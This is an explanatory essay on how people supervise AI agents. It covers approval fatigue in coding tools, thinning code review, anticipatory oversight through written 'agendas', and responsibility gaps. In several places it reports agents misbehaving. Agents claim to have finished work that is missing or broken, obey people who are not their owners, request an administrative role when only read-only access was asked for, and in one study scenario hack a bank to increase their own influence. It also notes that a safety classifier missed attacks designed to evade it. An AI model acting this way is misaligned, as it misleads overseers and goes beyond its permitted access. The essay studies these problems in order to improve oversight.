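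Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported much less favourable evidence about human approval. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but that alone doesn't show poor supervision, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

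An automated check, in which a classifier judges each action before it happens, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic announced these results in a post explaining why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Some may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and a developer guarding her own files would probably do better than the testers' 13.6%. The decline over a session resembles the one Mackworth found, though testers may also have cared less as time went on.

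Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can delete files or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Many developers who carefully review AI-written code still approve some of an AI agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review the code and how they approve the actions an agent takes while writing it. Reviewing the code doesn't replace checking the actions, since a command can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code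 and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving AI agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and for how long people had used AI agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. Developers who gave their AI agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when asked for approval. Wu and colleagues didn't aim for a representative sample, and the results are self-reported, though people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness in surveys.

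Expertise isn't enough to prevent trouble, since in 2026 AI developers' own AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised.

### Objecting afterwards

People actively supervise AI agents, but much of that supervision comes after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46%, with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. The pushback figures are approximate because a language model classified the messages. Developers who publish their logs may also be unusually engaged.

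Developers can often wait until an AI agent has written code before objecting to it, because the code doesn't affect other people until a developer adds it to the project. In these sessions, developers added only 59.4% of the agent's code. The agent rewrote some of the rest itself, and developers changed or deleted the remainder.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. But its example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. By that standard, almost everything the research leader wants her assistant to do is irreversible. She can't, for example, delete a letter that a student has already read.

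Objecting afterwards also requires an accurate account of what happened. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said AI agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and only 20% said they logged or audited their AI agents' actions. Someone who relies on the AI agent's closing summary therefore knows less about what happened than she may think.

### What happened when output doubled

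*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there submit each change to the shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

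The number of pull requests roughly tripled, partly because more people were contributing code, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The underlying numbers give less reason than these percentages to think that people had stopped reviewing. The table multiplies each share by the volume of pull requests, with early 2025 set to 100. The results are approximate because the shares and volumes may not cover exactly the same months.

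| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Some human review | 89 | 211 |
| A comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed and commented on more pull requests than before, but the amount of code that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Nobody can tell from the records how carefully reviewers read those.

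Throughout all this, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly level. This doesn't show that thinner review did no harm, because the code may be as good as before or reviewers may have become more lenient. He and colleagues say that the merge rate provides little information about quality once the review process has changed. According to a footnote, the rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, so the share that didn't get merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have caught more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more attempts.

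Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they happen after review. If reviewers had let through many more faulty changes, we would expect a larger share of pull requests to be reverts, but that share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. But someone has to notice a fault before developers can revert the change, and a security hole may stay hidden for years. Reverts per developer also rose by a factor of 1.4, although pull requests rose faster. He and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

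That modest finding is about the code and doesn't show how well people supervised the AI tools. The merge and revert rates could be much the same if the tools rarely made serious mistakes and reviewers approved everything without reading it. To tell whether review gave people control, we would need to know which changes would have been merged without it. The company could get an idea of this by planting faulty pull requests, as Anthropic did with commands.

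Other measures of review are just as hard to interpret. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same developer. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. Some agents may get easier tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention in general, though AI may have written some of the code that appeared to be human.

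Automated reviewers don't necessarily save people work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that when projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers had about 10% more pull requests to review, with about 14% more comments on each. Contributors apparently welcomed the tool and submitted more.

### One engineer and fifty workflows

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or platform while keeping its behavior the same. One engineer supervised the work, which involved about 50 workflows.

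Spending just one hour on each workflow would have taken him more than a working week, and an hour isn't long enough to read much unfamiliar code. One person in this position can decide how to divide the work, read samples and look into whatever fails. Automated tests have to check most of the rest by running the new program on many inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do.

A port suits this method unusually well because the old program supplies the right answers. The people who wrote the tests also put their judgment into them, so this one engineer had help from others. But a new program can pass every test and still mishandle an input that nobody tried, or be so tangled that nobody can repair it later. He therefore had much more secure control over the tested behaviour than over anything else about the program.

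The research leader has no such tests. She could compare the assistant's letters with her own old ones, but a letter declining an invitation can differ from all of them without being wrong.

### Where supervision works

People seem to supervise agents better when they have fewer and larger things to judge. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. A plan describes the whole job in terms the user cares about, and she sees it before the agent has done anything. Users may reject some plans as a matter of taste, and nobody has planted bad plans to see how many people catch, but the 39% figure does show that users don't approve everything.

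Seeing exactly what changed may also help people supervise agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines added and removed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. General care with code made no measurable difference, so diffs may help because they give people something specific to look at. Cautious people may also be more inclined to inspect diffs.

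In *SWE-chat*, code had fewer new security weaknesses when developers shared the writing with an AI agent. An automated scanner found 0.47 per thousand lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code and 0.15 when both contributed, close to the 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Supervision may not explain the whole gap, because developers may leave different kinds of projects to the agent than they share with it. But sharing the work keeps developers familiar with the code, which should help them notice when something is wrong.

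People can also use a second program to help them supervise. Claude Code's automated check allows routine actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. When an action is blocked, the AI agent finds another way or asks the user. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch, which a person who had already reviewed dozens of requests that day might have missed. The check still missed 7% of the attacks that an outside firm designed to get past it, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

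Such a check leaves a user with fewer requests to review, so she may read them more carefully. But it doesn't give her control over anything it wasn't designed to detect. For example, a program that blocks irreversible damage wouldn't stop an agent from sending a student a polite refusal.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said AI agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. The research leader will therefore have to choose what to check. If the assistant holds back only its replies to journalists and funders, she might have five letters a day to approve, and she can read each one next to the message it answers. She would then have a good chance of catching a leak to a newspaper. The other letters would go out as before, so she still wouldn't find out about the students until Friday.

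## Can control be exercised by setting the terms in advance?

If the research leader can't catch bad letters as they go out, she could try to decide beforehand what makes a good letter. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. The principal sets the conditions under which an AI agent acts, lets it act, examines what it did, and revises the conditions. She may still step in during the work, which they call reactive oversight, but she decides in advance when to do so.

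Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, illustrate the idea with a car's emergency brake. The brake acts too fast for the driver to correct it, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity before she sets off. They distinguish this from ordinary design by three features: the person makes the choice while the system is in service, makes it for one particular use, and can change it after seeing how the system behaves. Engineers who build a speed bump and never come back have only designed it, but they would be closer to overseeing it if they counted the cars every month and reshaped the bump.

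Baum and Laux also hold that setting terms shapes the process but, unlike stepping in, never makes a person causally necessary for a particular decision. That seems too strong, because the small college would have received a different answer under a different rule. But the rule gives the research leader no further chance to change a letter once the assistant has started on it.

### What supervisors, managers and economists already knew

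The proposal borrows from three older bodies of work on controlling work you don't do yourself. Its overall structure comes from Sheridan's five functions: planning and teaching before the work starts, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning afterwards. Sheridan developed his account for physical machinery, including remotely operated undersea equipment, where it is usually clear whether an operation has worked. An operator can check whether a mechanical arm has closed a valve, but there is no similarly clear test of whether a refusal was too curt for a nervous student.

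In *The Practice of Management* (1954), Peter Drucker advised managers who delegate a complex task to set goals and limits, stay out of the work, and assess the result. This works with a subordinate who already knows the organisation's aims, but Baum and colleagues conclude that the principal has to write these aims down for an AI agent.

Economists study delegation as a problem of unequal information, since a shop's owner can't see everything its manager does. Their remedies include a list of authorised actions, regular reports, and constraints that make deviations easier to detect. Baum and colleagues keep these remedies, but where economists worry about the manager's own interests, they worry that an AI agent may have or develop dispositions that don't match its instructions. Incentives can't help with that, so control has to depend more on the written terms.

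### A bad week made of good decisions

Those terms would have to prevent two failures of the mail assistant. In one, most of the people it turns away in a week are students. Suppose the research leader has ten free hours next week. Collaborators and journalists ask for meetings two weeks ahead, and by Monday they have taken nine of those hours. On Monday and Tuesday, six students each ask for an hour. The assistant gives one of them the last hour and truthfully tells the other five that the research leader has no time.

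Nobody could fault any of the five refusals. Students can't ask a fortnight ahead because they don't yet know when they will be stuck, though "first come, first served" sounds fair.

The other failure concerns unpublished manuscripts. A colleague in the field asks about the group's work, and a manuscript bears on his question, so the assistant forwards it. A few days later it does the same for another colleague. After half a dozen such exchanges, confidential work is circulating more widely than the group's rules allow, even if they would have allowed each exchange by itself.

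Baum and colleagues treat these as the same kind of failure, since in both the assistant responds to local reasons and misses the research leader's distal ones. But she can give the five students an hour next week, and most of them will have lost only some time, whereas she can't get the manuscripts back. Learning from experience is therefore a reasonable way to deal with the meetings, but the manuscripts need a limit set before the assistant sends anything.

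### Writing the agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written terms a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which overlap in practice: the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the AI agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it should hand back to a person. One for the mail assistant might begin like this:

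- **Purposes.** Answer everyone who has a claim on my time within two working days. If there isn't enough time for all of them, my students come before talks and interviews.
- **Limits of authority.** You may accept, decline and move meetings of up to an hour. You may not forward a manuscript, commit me to a payment, or give a reason for a refusal that isn't true.
- **Considerations.** Unpublished results belong to the whole group, and a hint can do as much damage as a figure. A conference can find another speaker, but a student usually can't find another supervisor.
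- **Handing back.** Ask me about anything from a funder or a newspaper. Ask me before you turn the same student away twice, or if you have refused more than two students in a week.

The last line restores reactive oversight and lets the assistant count something the research leader wouldn't notice in any single letter. The considerations include reasons because a bare rule offers no guidance for cases it doesn't cover.

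She doesn't have to think of all this from scratch, because many entries come with her roles. Her post at the university requires confidentiality, for example, and her job as a supervisor requires time for students. Roles also produce conflicts, and some choices are easy to miss. If her own standard of confidentiality is stricter than her university's, the agenda will contain one or the other, and she may not realise that she has chosen until she sees what the assistant sends.

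Even a careful agenda will have exceptions that nobody wrote down. By default, she may decline unsolicited media requests, but that default no longer holds if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. Philosophers call such reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. Baum and colleagues also draw on Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher who argues that the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a manuscript is unpublished is a reason not to send it to a reporter, but a reason to send it to the co-author who has to check it. If Dancy is right, no list of rules could be complete. Baum and colleagues adopt his view as a working assumption, and say they would give it up if agendas from many uses converged on stable general rules.

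The agenda binds the research leader as well. Once she has written that students come first, a student can hold her to it.

### Specify, run, inspect, revise

No one is expected to get an agenda right the first time. The research leader can test a draft on simulated or old mail before the assistant starts working under it, and she uses what she finds on Friday to write the next draft.

Besides catching mistakes, inspection can reveal expectations she held but never stated. If her first draft hadn't mentioned students, a summary sorted by type of correspondent would show five of six students refused and every journalist accepted, and she would realize that she had a priority she hadn't written down. Inspection can also reveal cases the agenda left open, such as a student needing help on the day a report is due. She may learn from her reaction to the assistant's choice which should come first,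 or that she doesn't know. Inspection also gives other people a chance to object. A student may point out that the hours now set aside for students clash with a laboratory class.

These reviews can happen at different intervals. The assistant might flag one letter before sending it, while the research leader reviews a week's work on Friday and a term's work in the holidays. She would rewrite the agenda more thoroughly if she became head of department.

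Baum and colleagues call the cycle a spiral because they think each round refines the agenda further, but nothing guarantees this. A new consideration can cancel an old conclusion, so a clause that protects students may also change how the assistant treats collaborators, even though the research leader had no complaint there. An agenda with sixty clauses is also harder to keep in mind than one with eight. She could rerun last month's mail after each revision and look for changes she didn't intend, though that takes time too.

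The software must also be able to represent reasons and exceptions without reducing them to a list of commands. It must keep records that a person can compare with the agenda, and no one could do that with a million separate justifications. Revisions must take effect reliably and before the next inspection.

### Where it can break down

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure by where in the cycle they arise. A single priority, putting students first, can fail in all four ways.

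| Failure | Where it arises | What happens to the priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Writing the agenda | The research leader leaves it out or puts it too vaguely |
| Translation | Passing the agenda to the software | The software treats it as an instruction to be friendly to students |
| Compliance | The run | The software represents it correctly but gives the hour to a persistent journalist |
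| Inspection | The review | The summary shows five refused students, and she doesn't open it |

Each kind of failure needs a different repair. Rewriting a clause helps when the specification was at fault, but may be useless when the system doesn't comply. The principal is responsible for specification, while translation and compliance depend on how the maker built the system. Inspection can fail on either side, because the principal may skip it or the system's records may be unreadable.

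In practice she may find it hard to tell which failure she has, because the student gets the same polite refusal in every case. She could ask the assistant to restate the priority in its own words, but it might restate it perfectly and still not act on it. Trying several versions of the clause on the same past messages would tell her more. If the refusals change with the wording, the clause was probably at fault; if they don't, she should complain to the company.

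### Oversight on paper

Baum and colleagues first consider the objection that an agenda may create an illusion of control. It leaves documents, inspection records and a history of revisions, which look like control whether or not anyone exercises it. Suppose the university requires an agenda for every mail assistant, and most staff copy the sample from the website and tick a box on Fridays. The university can then report that people oversee all of its assistants, even though the letters haven't changed.

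The law could increase this risk. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to monitor and stop high-risk systems. They add that writing the agenda might fall under Article 26, which covers organisations that use such systems. An organisation that needs proof of compliance has a reason to prefer documents that are easy to produce.

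They reply that the framework doesn't prevent the illusion but makes it identifiable, because a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection looks at patterns over many actions. That helps only if someone with no stake in the answer does the inspecting, and in this example the people who would have to notice the ritual are the ones performing it. An auditor could test whether the clause about students has any effect by deleting it from a copy of the agenda, running both versions on the same mail, and comparing the letters.

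Luck raises a different problem. Two research leaders might write the same agenda with equal care, and only one of them receives the strange letter that it doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues accept this, and think anticipatory oversight moves the luck from the single action to whether the agenda happens to fit the cases that come up. The unlucky leader would still owe an explanation, but she may have a good excuse.

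They also concede that the cycle is demanding. The research leader needs time every week to read and revise, and an employer or funder may dictate clauses she wouldn't have chosen. The people affected need some way to object, which is hard because each of the five students sees one reasonable refusal and doesn't know about the other four. Somebody would have to show them the pattern before they could contest it.

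### Cases nobody foresaw

A more basic worry is that the cases that matter most are the ones nobody thought of. Suppose a student asks to move a meeting and mentions, in the middle of a long message, that she is thinking of quitting her doctorate. The assistant finds a new date and sends a friendly confirmation. The agenda doesn't forbid this, but the research leader would have wanted to call the student that afternoon.

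Baum and colleagues ask only for what the principal can put into words so far, and they rely on the cycle for the rest. They never claim that an agenda can be complete. This approach works well for cases that recur and do little harm the first time, but poorly for the student, who may have left by the time the research leader adds a clause about her.

A general instruction to hand back anything unusual might help, and the research leader wouldn't have to predict each case. But the assistant would have to recognise what is unusual, and this message looks like thirty others about moving a meeting. Baum and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models handled ready-made moral examples well but struggled to pick out morally relevant details when they were mixed with irrelevant ones. Newer models may do better.

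*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* relies more on the AI agent's judgment at the time. In its example, a personal AI agent notices that a computer system at its user's workplace has a problem, that relatives are writing about an event at the children's school, and that the user has been sitting still for hours. The problem at work should come first, unless one of the relatives writes that a child has been hurt. The paper proposes a standing mandate, which the user can revoke, that lets the agent decide each time whether to act, ask, wait or keep quiet. This covers cases that no list would contain, but it leaves more decisions to the software.

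### Terms that the software ignores

An agenda gives no control over an AI agent that doesn't follow it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this and call an agenda without a working mechanism behind it mere "articulated intent". They want developers both to train agents to respond to reasons and to build barriers that hold however the agents are inclined to act.

A barrier can enforce only part of the agenda. It can enforce "you may not forward a manuscript" by refusing every attachment, but not "a hint can do as much damage as a figure", because someone or something has to judge what counts as a hint. The research leader can therefore be most confident about her crudest terms. The considerations, which were the reason for writing an agenda instead of a list of settings, depend on how well the model interprets and follows them.

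Baum and colleagues call the record of deployed AI agents "sobering". They cite live tests in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to make AI agents fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some of the AI agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported that a task was complete when it wasn't. These tests show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Still, the false reports are a problem for any inspection that relies on the AI agent's own account of the week.

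They conclude that if effective oversight of high-risk AI agents has to be partly anticipatory, and present systems can't meet the conditions for that, people should postpone using such systems. This protects the theory from the charge that it excuses bad software, but it also means that, for now, the theory may give better guidance on what not to deploy than on how to control what people already use.

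### In, on and over the loop

Baum and colleagues present their proposal as filling in a category that other researchers had already identified, but the agreement is looser than they suggest. One of their sources is the work of Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber, American engineering researchers who classify the ways people and AI systems can share work. In *Preposition Salad* (2025), they complain that people use terms like "human-in-the-loop" inconsistently. The phrase usually means that nothing happens without a human contribution, while a human "on the loop" can stop or change a process that would otherwise run by itself.

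They add a human "over the loop". A later review, *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, explains this as "a position of power with respect to system goals and constraints", an explanation Baum and colleagues quote. But Singh and Szajnfarber's (2025) slides in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* seem to use the term for someone who gives general directions while the AI is operating, or feedback after it has acted. In their simulated minefield, for example, a person can tell the program that picks the route to be more cautious or more aggressive. This instruction is a bit like an agenda with one entry, except that the person can change it along the way. It includes no reasons and no conditions for handing back.

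The other source, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. By that definition, writing an agenda and never looking at the results wouldn't be oversight, and Baum and colleagues would agree. Both papers also include review after the fact. Gaube and colleagues want people to study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain it or change how an organisation uses it, which resembles the inspection phase.

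Gaube and colleagues discuss anticipatory oversight in one sentence. They write that systems of several interacting models or AI agents might also require guardrails before deployment, because people may be unable to oversee them in real time. Baum and colleagues exclude such systems and consider one principal and an AI agent that answers to her. Their analysis of responsibility would need further work to cover a case where the mail assistant starts negotiating dates with a collaborator's assistant.

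The agreement is also less independent than it looks, since Baum, Langer and Laux co-wrote the Dagstuhl paper, and Baum and Laux wrote the taxonomy with the emergency brake.

### What evidence would help

Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account. They report no experiment, no interviews with people who have written an agenda, and no system that uses one. They list open questions, including how people write agendas in practice, which tools turn reasons back into flat rules, and how much material a person can inspect before her attention fades. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* is also theoretical, and its author works for the company Wyrde AI.

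A direct test wouldn't be very hard to design. Researchers could give fifty academics the same month of mail and the same assistant. Half would write a full agenda and revise it weekly, and the others would write a few lines and choose some settings. The researchers would include messages that could trigger both of the failures the paper describes, along with a few like the one from the student who may give up. At the end, each academic would read all the letters the assistant had sent for them and mark the ones they would not have wanted. If the agendas prevented only a few bad letters and took three hours a week, most people would reasonably stick with the settings.

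The minefield simulation gives some idea of the problems such a test might run into. Singh and Szajnfarber compared several ways of dividing the work between a human and an AI, including the one with general directions, though the humans were simulated too. The arrangement, the terrain and the combination of the two all affected the results. When they enlarged the map but kept the density of mines the same, some arrangements did much better or worse relative to the others. An agenda that works for thirty messages an hour might likewise fail at three hundred, even if the messages were no harder to answer.

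## Who is held responsible for what a person and an AI agent do together?

Suppose the research leader wrote a careful agenda for the mail assistant and read its letters every Friday, but it still told a journalist about an unpublished result of one of her doctoral students. The student can no longer be the first to announce it. The research leader may owe the student something even if she had no control over that disclosure. Being responsible for a harm can mean deserving blame for it, having to explain it or having to pay for it, and people who disagree about responsibility for AI sometimes mean different things by it.

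### A lift that learns

Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines. The buyer learns from the operating manual what a device will do, so control passes from the maker to the user, and responsibility goes with it. For a candle, common knowledge takes the place of a manual. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

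A lift in an office tower might learn from the traffic where to wait. Suppose it leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so the maker couldn't have predicted this. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so the mistake isn't an ordinary defect. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machines, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, and thinks traditional ideas of responsibility can't close this gap in responsibility.

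Matthias relies on the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. But he moves rather quickly from "nobody could predict this event" to "nobody is responsible for it". A person who throws a firework into a crowd is responsible for any injuries, even though they can't predict whom it will hit. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. It is close to the main point in the mail assistant case, because the student wants to know whether the company should have released the assistant and whether the research leader should have let it read the manuscript. Both could have considered those questions without foreseeing the exact letter. A responsibility gap would remain only for kinds of harm that nobody could have expected.

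The mail assistant also changes differently from the lift. Its language model normally stays the same until the company replaces it. The company can therefore test each version before release, although no test covers every message the assistant will receive.

Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap has much to do with machines. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from advanced technology. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the supposedly new problem is one of two moral problems, depending on what kind of agency we think AI has. It may be the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that no individual seems responsible. Otherwise, we have to accept that a collective can be responsible as a whole, which is close to the hybrid-agency thesis.

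### The lorry driver

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when many people contribute to an outcome, too many of them are responsible rather than too few. He calls this responsibility abundance. By "responsible" he means answerable, which is to say that others can intelligibly ask the person for the reasons she thought justified what she did. An eyewitness to an accident can describe it but isn't answerable for it.

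Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if both of these are true:

- she caused the harm;
- she already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition requires fault, so he calls this strict moral answerability. His main example comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has driven carefully and maintained his vehicle runs over a child through bad luck. He caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. So the parents may demand an answer from him, even if he can truthfully say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

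Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, that reason still applies, so you should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver had a reason to keep the child safe. He can't do that any more, but he can explain himself to the parents, acknowledge his part and assure them that he takes their loss seriously. If he dismissed it as bad luck, he would also be insulting them.

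Strict answerability is milder than strict liability in law, under which courts can make people pay or even convict them no matter how careful they were. The lorry driver has to answer for what happened, but he can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

Most philosophers who write about answerability disagree with Kiener. David Shoemaker holds that we answer only for what reflects our judgment, and the driver has no reason to judge differently next time. Shoemaker also objects that people can't be answerable unless they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the driver had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, adopt Kiener's reply that the driver had no opportunity when the child ran out but did have one earlier, when he could take precautions against accidents in general.

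Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of such cases but admits that his argument isn't conclusive. A critic could agree that the driver should visit the parents and call this decency rather than responsibility. However, the parents would probably think a passer-by cold for walking on without speaking to them, whereas they would have a complaint against the driver for doing the same. That difference favours Kiener. If the critic accepts that the parents have a right to an answer, the disagreement over the word may not matter much.

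### Answering for the assistant

When a driverless lorry hits someone, Kiener's candidates for responsibility include the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked that it met standards, the designers of its warning signals and the people using it. Several parties could likewise be held responsible for the leak to the journalist. The research leader gave the assistant access to her mail, and her position obliged her to protect the group's work. The company built a product that repeats what it reads, and it is also obliged to guard against leaks.

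Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person responsible does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. If the research leader wrote a good agenda and the software failed to follow it, she and the company are each fully answerable. The student can ask both of them to answer, and neither can refuse on the grounds that the other is responsible. People still have to decide who should answer first, but Baum and colleagues consider this a manageable organisational problem.

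Suppose one of the students whose meetings the assistant declined asks the research leader why. The leader could justify the refusals by arguing that the other commitments were more urgent. She could admit that the agenda was wrong but explain that she couldn't reasonably have known. She might show that the assistant didn't send the letter, or that her role didn't require her to prevent the harm. If none of these is true, she can still apologise. The student has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the model weighed the student's request.

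The research leader is answerable for the leak because she had some control over it, in that she could have taken precautions earlier. Such control can be very slight, since almost anyone who uses an AI agent could have chosen not to. If the university requires all staff to use the assistant and fixes its settings, she has no influence over the leak either beforehand or when it happens. She may still owe the student a short conversation, but the university will have to explain most of what happened.

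Explaining a harm doesn't compensate the victim. Baum and colleagues say that strict answerability ensures that somebody owes an account of the harm, but that who must pay is a separate question. A victim with large losses may reasonably prefer an insurance payout to sincere explanations from several people.

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener asks whether someone could close a responsibility gap by declaring that she takes responsibility. A company might do this when it launches a product. The declaration wouldn't make the product easier to control at first, but it might later. If the company has to answer for it every time it replaces the model overnight and the letters change, it has a reason to announce the replacement and test it first. Responsibility can lead to control in this way, but only if whoever is held responsible can change something.

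### The person closest to the machine

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, worries that blame often falls on the wrong person. In a 2019 article she introduced the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technical system, despite having had little control over that system.

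One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed it had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that height suddenly had to take over. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but "human error" was an incomplete explanation of either accident because other people had designed the panel and the handover.

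The administrator who watches the mail assistant's outgoing letters could easily become a moral crumple zone and take the blame for a leak he had no way to stop. His job title suggests that he should have caught it. If the university disciplines him, the student may feel that someone has been held responsible. But the company will have no new reason to change its product, and the next administrator won't be able to stop a leak either.

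Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how often it occurs. It is also unclear whether ordinary people blame the nearest human when they know all the facts.

### Who hacked the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied how people judge a user and an AI system that together cause harm. British and American participants read that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

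In the first study's scenario, Brown only asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 and Brown 42.2 for causing the losses. In explaining their ratings, they most often mentioned what each party intended or could foresee.

The second study varied how much Brown decided. When he set only the goal, participants again rated the AI as more of a cause than him, by 79.5 to 50.9. When he also told it to hack the bank, they rated him higher, at 82 to the AI's 62.2. In another version, he told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign but didn't ask it to do anything, and it decided that money would increase its own influence. The ratings were almost the same as when he had set only the goal, and participants still rated his blame at 49 out of 100.

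A third study swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table shows the average ratings for causing the losses in the second and third studies.

| What happened | Brown | The AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown orders the hacking, the AI does it | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chooses both goal and means | 48.0 | 78.1 |
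| The AI orders the hacking, Brown does it | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| The AI asks for money, Brown chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 |

When one party explicitly ordered the hacking, participants rated the human higher, whether he gave the order or carried it out. When the instruction was vague, they gave the higher rating to whoever chose to hack, but they still rated the human, Brown, higher for that choice (92.7) than the AI (79.5). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has little freedom to refuse an order, while a human could have said no. In an earlier study with two humans, participants gave the higher rating to the one who carried out the order.

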